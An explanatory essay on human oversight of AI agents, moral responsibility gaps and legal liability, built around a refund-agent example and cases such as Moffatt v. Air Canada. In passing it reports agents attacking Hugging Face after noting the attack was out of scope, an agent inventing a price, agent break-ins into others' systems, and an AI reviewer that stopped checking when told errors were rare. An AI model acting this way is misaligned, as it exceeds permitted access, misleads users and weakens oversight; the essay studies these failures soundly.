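Anthropic's February 2026 study has the largest published data on what users actually do. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, so the agent never had to wait for permission. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

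Anthropic suggests that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure what share of an agent's mistakes people catch. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if nobody watched more closely. Some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default they never liked.

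People can intervene less without the work getting worse. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled.

Anthropic sampled tool calls from other companies' agents and found that 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

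A 0.8% rate per call can still mean a high risk per run, because agents make many calls. If every call had that chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 55% of the time. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of agent, so many runs will have none and some will have several.

These findings cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the data, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying records. Where staff could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, excluding any later review it can't see. Anthropic also can't distinguish real actions from tests in the sample, which gives extra weight to agents that make many calls.

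### Four ways to involve a person

People can oversee an agent by approving each step, watching it work and interrupting if necessary, reviewing its results, or answering when it stops to ask a question.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | Where it tends to fail | For refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Any harmful action, before it happens | Approval becomes a habit | A clerk confirms every lookup, message and payment |
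| Monitoring and interrupting | Harm that develops slowly enough to stop | Attention lapses, or the agent is too fast | A clerk watches a live list with a stop button |
| Reviewing results | Bad results that haven't yet taken effect | Silent faults, and forbidden steps that leave no trace in the result | A clerk checks each refund before the shop pays it |
| Stopping to ask | Errors in the cases passed to a person | Errors in all the other cases | A clerk decides only the doubtful claims |

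Approving each step works only as well as the person reading the requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval, but people are most likely to miss a bad request when it arrives among many good ones. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and gains from less friction, but the research on attention supports its argument. Approval probably works best when the scaffold requires it only for a few consequential actions.

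Monitoring works only if people can react in time. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. With software, designers can also slow the action down. If the shop held every gift-card refund for an hour, a clerk would have time to stop one that would otherwise be immediate and final.

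Reviewing results gets harder to justify as agents improve. Suppose a check costs the shop $2 of a clerk's time and a wrong refund costs it $54. If the clerk catches every error, checking pays for itself when more than 3.7% of refunds are wrong. If the clerk catches only 39% of errors, as in the programming experiment, the threshold rises to about 9.5%. Below the threshold, a shop that cares only about money would stop checking and accept the errors. Software firms have already responded to large amounts of AI-written code by reading less of it.

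*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found similar behavior in an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to check AI-drafted summaries of company accounts, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or nine, switching from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. This is not direct evidence about people, but a company that replaces its human reviewers with a model, and tells the model that errors are rare, may end up with no checking.

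### When the agent has to ask

Having the agent stop and ask uses the least human attention. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic thinks the pattern suggests that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

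When an agent refers the decisions it doubts to a person, the number of errors caught depends on discrimination, or how well the agent's doubts match its actual errors. Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, and a clerk has time to review 200. If the agent chooses those 200 no better than chance, about 20 of its errors will be among them and 80 will go through unseen. If its choice includes 70 of the errors, only 30 will go through unseen, with no extra work for the clerk.

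*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY, which measured how much human review two systems needed. When the systems worked alone, their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks, which a company comparing the two by accuracy would not have expected.

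An agent also has to act on its doubts. The agent that couldn't find the aquarium's youth price had an obvious reason to ask, but made up a number instead. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of scope. The scaffold should therefore force the agent to stop under fixed conditions, such as a refund above $100, a new payment method or a missing record. The agent can also stop to ask its own questions, but the shop doesn't have to depend on them.

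### When the law requires a person

Lawmakers often require human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. Green also warns that these policies can shift blame. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person will check it, then hold that person responsible when the check fails. The overseer may have had a minute per case and no way to see how the system reached its answer, which falls far short of what ethicists call meaningful human control.

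Green wrote about governments' decision-making algorithms, before companies used agents widely. A reviewer who catches 39% of errors is still better than none, but Green's argument shows that having a reviewer is a poor reason to deploy a system that would otherwise be unacceptable.

The European Union's AI Act takes some account of these problems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

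- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These duties cover seeing, judging and stopping what a system does, but Article 14 doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have or require a person to approve every action. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, simple training doesn't remove the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives providers and deployers unequal responsibility for reducing this bias.

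Under the strictest rule, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps most with errors that are easy to see. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 75% of the silent faults in one task and 8% in another. At those rates, two reviewers working independently would catch about 94% of the faults in the first task and 15% in the second.

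Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the stand-alone systems on the high-risk list are limited to specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that issues refunds would probably not be on the list, but one that screens job applicants could be.

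These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for those systems. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives August 2, 2028.

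Regulators also have no settled way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but testing whether people press it when they should requires an experiment. An employer could plant errors among the applications its agent has screened and count how many the reviewers find. With about 100 planted errors, it could measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. But Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, so the employer would have to spread the errors over many ordinary cases.

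## Who is morally responsible for an agent's error

Some philosophers argue that when certain machines harm someone, nobody may be to blame, even if a person who did the same thing would clearly be at fault. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for the harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose the shop has used its refund agent for six months without trouble. Then the developer replaces the model behind it with a newer version. Nobody at the shop requested the change or knew about it.

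The next day a customer asks for a $54.04 refund on a water bottle. Her adult daughter, who has the same name and postcode, once bought the same bottle, so the search tool returns two customer numbers. The old model always asked for an email address in this situation, although the shop's policy doesn't mention it. The new model takes the first number and refunds the daughter's order to her gift card. By the time the mother complains, the daughter has spent the money.

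The shop's automatic checks did not flag the refund, because the amount matched the order and the card belonged to the account. A clerk also reviews the day's refunds, but she has one hour for 400 of them, or nine seconds each. She sees the order number, item and amount for each refund, and all three looked right for this one.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

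1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody had that control over this act of the machine, or could have foreseen it.
3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. An operator who relies on the manual takes over control from the manufacturer, along with the responsibility. For example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

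A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and no engineer could have removed them all. If it runs on a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned, and people can only test it and watch how it behaves.

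Unlike the lift, most language models don't keep learning while in use. The developer trains the model and then releases a fixed version, so the shop's agent had the same model until the night of the update and a different one afterwards. This makes the model easier to test than a lift that never stops changing. But Matthias's point about neural networks still applies, because neither the developer nor the shop could have inspected the new model and found a rule to take the first number.

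Sparrow imagines an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and if it is truly autonomous, they could neither predict nor control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered the aircraft's deployment but didn't choose the target. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it. For Sparrow, this means it must be able to suffer in a way that would make us owe it compensation if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent.

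Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand enough to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

Sparrow's argument supports a responsibility gap for refund agents less than it might seem to. By "autonomous" he means that a machine acts for ends that are in some sense its own, which requires much more than running without supervision. He compares using a merely unpredictable weapon to firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. If a refund agent is only unpredictable, then by Sparrow's reasoning whoever at the shop decided to use it would be responsible for its errors.

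### Choosing to deploy

The shop's manager also acted when he decided that the agent could pay refunds before anyone checked them, and he had full control over that decision. The argument for a responsibility gap leaves this out because it covers only the moment of payment.

Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility "tracing". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains it with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

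Matthias accepts part of this. He says in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls that "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also thinks society can't do without learning machines, because some tasks are too complex for simpler ones. In the shop's case, though, the decision to deploy the agent probably matters most, because the shop had a safer option. Clerks used to handle refunds and could do so again.

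Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The shop could name a director to answer for whatever its agents do, so that customers would know whom to complain to. But if the director could do nothing to prevent an error, it is hard to see how volunteering to answer for it would put her at fault.

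### Foreseeing the kind of error

The manager could foresee that the agent would sometimes pay the wrong person or the wrong sum, even though nobody foresaw that this mother's refund would go to her daughter. Agents had already made wrong refunds in Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests.

Matthias doesn't think that knowing how reliable a system is helps to assign responsibility for its errors. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors. His view seems right about a single error but wrong about the decision to accept the risk. We blame a driver who reads messages at the wheel even though he can't know which pedestrian he will hit.

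Someone can foresee a risk and still be blameless. A surgeon knows that some of her patients will die, but we blame her for a death only if she was careless. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it could accept the same from AI if the makers keep failures as rare as technology allows and minimise both the total risk and the risk to each person.

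Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers alone decide how safe is safe enough, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, and the public may reasonably disagree. Courts have faced a similar problem with doctors and have moved away from relying only on the profession's own opinion of what counts as negligent.

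The shop's case shows how hard it is to set the standard. If a search returns two customers once in every 2,000 requests, a replay of 300 past requests has only a 14% chance of including such a case, so a shop that tested the new model this way would probably have missed the fault. But a programmer could have added a few lines of code to make the scaffold stop whenever a search returned two customers, and they would have worked with any model. Whether the shop was careless depends on whether a competent programmer should have thought of this, and programmers haven't been building refund agents long enough to agree on that.

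### Too many people to blame

Several people could have prevented the wrong payment. The developer's staff could have announced the update. The shop's programmer could have dealt with double matches, the manager could have delayed gift-card refunds by an hour, and someone could have given the clerk more time. Each can truthfully say that the others could have stopped it too. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it is older than AI. Large companies and government departments have long done harm that no single employee intended or could have prevented alone.

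Contrary to Matthias, Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. This fits the refund case well. One person's blame doesn't reduce another's, so the programmer's oversight doesn't excuse the manager. But the mother may be no better off, because if five people are each slightly at fault, each may apologize and refer her to somebody else.

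Others also deny that new technology creates the gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that it does, which is shared by pessimists who want to scale AI back and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, locate the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced machine. If they are right, the same puzzle should arise without AI, and it does in the shop example. If a software company had quietly changed an ordinary search program to list customers in a different order, a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake, and it would have been just as hard to decide whom to blame.

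Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that we should sometimes welcome them. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone, as when deciding which of two dying patients gets the last bed in intensive care. If a machine makes that choice, no doctor has to carry the guilt. This is a benefit, though the patient's family may want a person to have faced the decision. His argument doesn't help the shop, because the refund wasn't a tragic choice. It had a right answer, which the agent could have found by asking for an email address.

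### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, people usually find someone to blame for a harm. When an agent makes an error, an angry manager may well blame the clerk whose name is on the review, although she had little control over what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the clerk would take the blame and so protect the reputation of the system and its designers.

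In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened and didn't. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this focus is too simple, because Uber had chosen to test features that weren't yet safe on a public road, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Uber and the authorities therefore seem to share the blame, and both owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

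The operator may still have been at fault. A crumple zone is unfair when the person lacked a fair chance to prevent the harm. An operator whose only job is to watch the road has a better chance than a clerk with nine seconds and a screen that doesn't show the customer's request. Green's warning about blaming the overseer of a faulty system closely fits the clerk's position.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent independently of the others.

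| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How it could be missing in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for a wrong they intended, knew about or could control | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons and actions to each other | Nobody can tell the mother why the agent chose her daughter's account |
| Public accountability | Public officials explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them | It doesn't apply to a shop, but would if the agent paid out state benefits |
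| Active responsibility | People work to prevent harm and achieve shared goals | Nobody thought it was their job to watch for model updates |

The gap in active responsibility is probably the most serious one at the shop, because the other failures followed from it. It may have arisen because the manager didn't realise he had a duty to watch for updates, or because he knew but lacked the time, skill or motivation. Training would help with ignorance, but not if his bosses reward him only for cutting the cost of refunds.

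Better explanations of the model's behaviour would close only part of the gap in moral accountability. Even if engineers worked out after a month why the new model prefers the first number, that wouldn't mean anyone could have predicted it. The mother may also care less about the model than about why the shop let it pay refunds unchecked, which the manager can explain without knowing anything about neural networks.

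Public accountability matters more when people can't choose another provider. When government offices decided cases by hand, the official who met the citizen had much of the discretion. Software moves that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of US states' welfare systems, in which contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain their software's mistakes. A benefits office would have the same difficulty getting an agent's mistakes explained if a developer could replace the agent's model overnight.

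Compensation can't close all four gaps. A fund that repaid every customer automatically would give the mother her $54.04, but nobody would have to explain the error or stop it from happening again.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems to prevent responsibility gaps. These systems include the people and the organisation as well as the software. The proposal relies on meaningful human control, an idea that began in the debate over autonomous weapons as a demand that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this idea into two conditions.

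Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, across a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't come up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies in photos. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

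The new refund model has a similar fault. The agent takes the first number in the search results, which is right whenever the search returns only one customer, so it could pass hundreds of tests. But it is choosing whom to pay by the order of the list rather than by who is owed the money, which is the shop's reason for paying.

Tracing requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what the system can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that role. On the morning of the payment, nobody met these requirements. The developer's staff knew about the new model but not about the shop's double matches. The shop's programmer knew about its customer records but not that the model had changed. Together they knew enough to prevent the error, but tracing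 requires that a single person know enough.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some unsupervised systems can still be under meaningful human control, such as a self-driving car that has its own lane and signs it can read. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The shop's clerk is more like that person.

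The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging people after it fails. They leave open whose reasons the system should follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An agent that refuses as many valid claims as possible because the shop wants it to may be under excellent control. If tracing fails, someone still has to decide who should have prevented that failure.

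In the refund case, the manager was mainly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who rely on a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, should check the cockpit before take-off, but he has to trust the engineers and mechanics for much of it, and if they let him down, the responsibility goes back to them. The manager also had to trust the developer about the model, but he could have asked whether it might change.

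### What each party owes

Blame, explanation, repair and prevention don't all have to fall on the same party. For the case as described, a reasonable division would be:

| Party | Blame | Explanation | Repair | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some, if it knew that businesses ran unattended agents on the model and gave no notice | Tell the shop what changed and when | Help the shop find other affected refunds | Announce updates; let businesses keep a fixed version while they test |
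| Shop (deployer) | Most, if it had no plan for updates | Tell the mother what happened and why nobody checked first | Pay her $54.04 at once | Stop on double matches; rerun tests after every change |
| Clerk (reviewer) | Little or none | Say what she saw and how long she had | None | Report that nine seconds is too short |
| Mother (user) | None | Give accurate details of her order | None | None |

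The shop should repay the mother even if it did nothing wrong, because it took her bottle back and still has her money. It shouldn't make her wait while it argues with the developer.

Small changes to the case would shift the blame. If the developer had announced the update a month earlier and the manager had ignored the email, the manager would deserve nearly all of the blame. If the developer had promised to keep the same version and replaced it anyway, the developer would deserve most of it. The clerk would deserve some if she had seen both customers' names, had ten minutes to think, and approved the refund without reading it.

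In another version of the case, nobody is to blame. Suppose the developer gave notice, the shop tested hundreds of varied cases including double matches, and the new model still failed on a combination of details that no competent programmer would have thought to try. That would be a true gap in culpability, but a fairly harmless one. The shop would still owe the mother her money and an explanation, and it would have to add the new case to its tests. If it left the agent running unchanged and the same failure happened a week later, it could no longer claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

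## Who is legally liable for an agent's error

A court can make a company pay for a harm even if nobody there deserves moral blame. When the shop's agent sent the mother's $54.04 to her daughter, the shop still owed the mother a refund under its own returns policy, however careful it had been. Nobody can sue an agent, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so anyone who suffers a loss has to claim it from a person or a company.

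### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame software for an error, and it failed. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

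Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. In his view, customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

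Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

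The ruling sets very little precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the legal academic Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The airline never explained why it shouldn't be liable for the chatbot, so Rivers had no serious argument to answer. The airline also relied on contract terms without providing a copy, and a company that does provide them might do better. Unlike an agent, the chatbot only gave information and took no actions.

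A California law, AB 316, now rules out the same excuse. Since January 1, 2026, defendants who built, adapted or used an AI system can't defend themselves by blaming the system, according to PYMNTS. They can still raise other defenses, such as that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that somebody else caused it, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Contracts that an agent makes

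What the claimant has to prove depends on the kind of claim:

| Route | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement that binds the other side, a breach of it, and usually a loss |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between them |
| Product liability | A product with a defect or inadequate warnings, and an injury this caused; usually not carelessness |
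| Computer misuse (US federal law) | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation and, for a private claim, at least $5,000 in losses |

A breach of contract claim is often the easiest way for a customer to get compensation, because a company that breaks its promise usually has to pay even if it was careful. The difficult question is whether an agent's promise counts as the company's.

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, with that party's consent and under its control, so software agents don't qualify. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. This makes it harder for a company to avoid liability, because it can't argue that a tool was pursuing its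 own business, as an employer sometimes can about an employee.

A company that sells software can be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with the argument that a vendor of hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

US law on electronic contracts already covers deals made without human review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" partly as a program that initiates actions or responds to records without an individual's review at the time. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because such a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract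 would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has similar rules, and Proskauer reports that every state except New York has adopted it.

These laws were written for simpler programs, and an agent can misread what its user wants. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The hotel has a good argument for holding the user to the booking, because it couldn't see the user's instructions and the user chose the agent. Its argument is weaker if the agent plainly made a mistake, such as offering $20,000 for a $200 room, because courts can cancel a contract when one side knew the other was mistaken.

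But that rule is hard to apply when software acts on both sides. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program that profited, and let the trades stand. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developers of a language model don't write rules for particular deals, so what they knew may reveal little about any one deal.

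A bill by Senator Mark Warner, S. 5051, could make such disputes easier to settle. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop ways to record what a user has authorised an agent to do and when the user withdraws permission. These records would help most when an agent exceeds a clear limit, and much less when the instruction was vague, such as "a good hotel".

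### Proving that someone was careless

Negligence matters most to people who have no contract with the company. A common test of reasonable care in American law comes from Judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that a person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the shop handles 400 requests a day and one search in 2,000 returns two customers. That makes about 73 double matches a year. If the agent picks the wrong customer in half of them and each mistake costs $54, the expected loss is about $2,000 a year. A few lines of code that stop the agent on a double match would probably cost less, so the shop was careless if it should have known about the problem.

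The formula is harder to apply to behaviour nobody has seen before, because P is unknown. The claimant usually has to show only that the company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a developer that gives a capable model internet access would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee unauthorised access to other people's systems.

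Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose a claimant argues that a stricter instruction would have prevented the error. An expert could rerun the request with that instruction, but if the agent makes the mistake only one time in ten, a single correct run proves almost nothing. The expert would need many runs, as well as the same version of the model and a full record of what the agent had read, both of which the company being sued usually controls.

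Courts are also often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship. Moffatt had one as a customer, but a stranger who loses money through an agent's mistake may not.

### Agents as defective products

Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but a court must first accept that the agent is a product. Courts used to treat much software as a service or as information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against an AI chatbot company proceed, without deciding whether the company was liable.

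A defect is also hard to define for a system that everyone knows will sometimes fail. If an agent sends one in 10,000 refunds to the wrong person, the claimant can't prove a defect just by pointing to her own case. She would probably have to show that a safer design was available or that the developer failed to warn the shop.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link if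 the claimant shows that it is likely.

These rules would help someone injured by an agent, but not most people in the refund cases. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves, so the mother couldn't use it to recover her $54.04.

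In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's own law.

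### Hacking without a hacker's intent

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. If an agent breaks into a computer while pursuing an unrelated task, its developer may not have known about the break-in. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether to rely on the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or a new law.

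The first appeals ruling on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) concerned Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with an assistant that can find and buy products for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported Amazon's position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords with that party. A lower court sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

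On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban. It decided that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to succeed on its claims under the CFAA or the similar California law.

The ruling helps developers, but probably less than it first appears. It concerned a preliminary ban and was not a final verdict, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only on the facts presented. One of those facts, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), was that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". It took screenshots on the user's computer and relied on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's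 servers. A court could reach a different result for an agent that works overnight on its developer's own machines.

Under the court's reasoning, OpenAI also couldn't pass responsibility for the Hugging Face attack to a customer, because it was running the agents itself. Intent would be a harder problem for a claimant. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under the same California law that Amazon relied on, so a court may soon have to decide whether a company can break that law through agents it didn't mean to send.

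### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on October 1, 2026 that would partly replace intent with recklessness as the standard for liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

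The bill's standard for developers would reach much further than present law. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could rarely claim ignorance, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The bill wouldn't cover a wrong refund or a defamatory post, because neither is hacking. Experts on an October panel warned against assuming criminal intent just because a developer's agent broke the law (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). That concern applies more strongly to prison sentences than to compensation.

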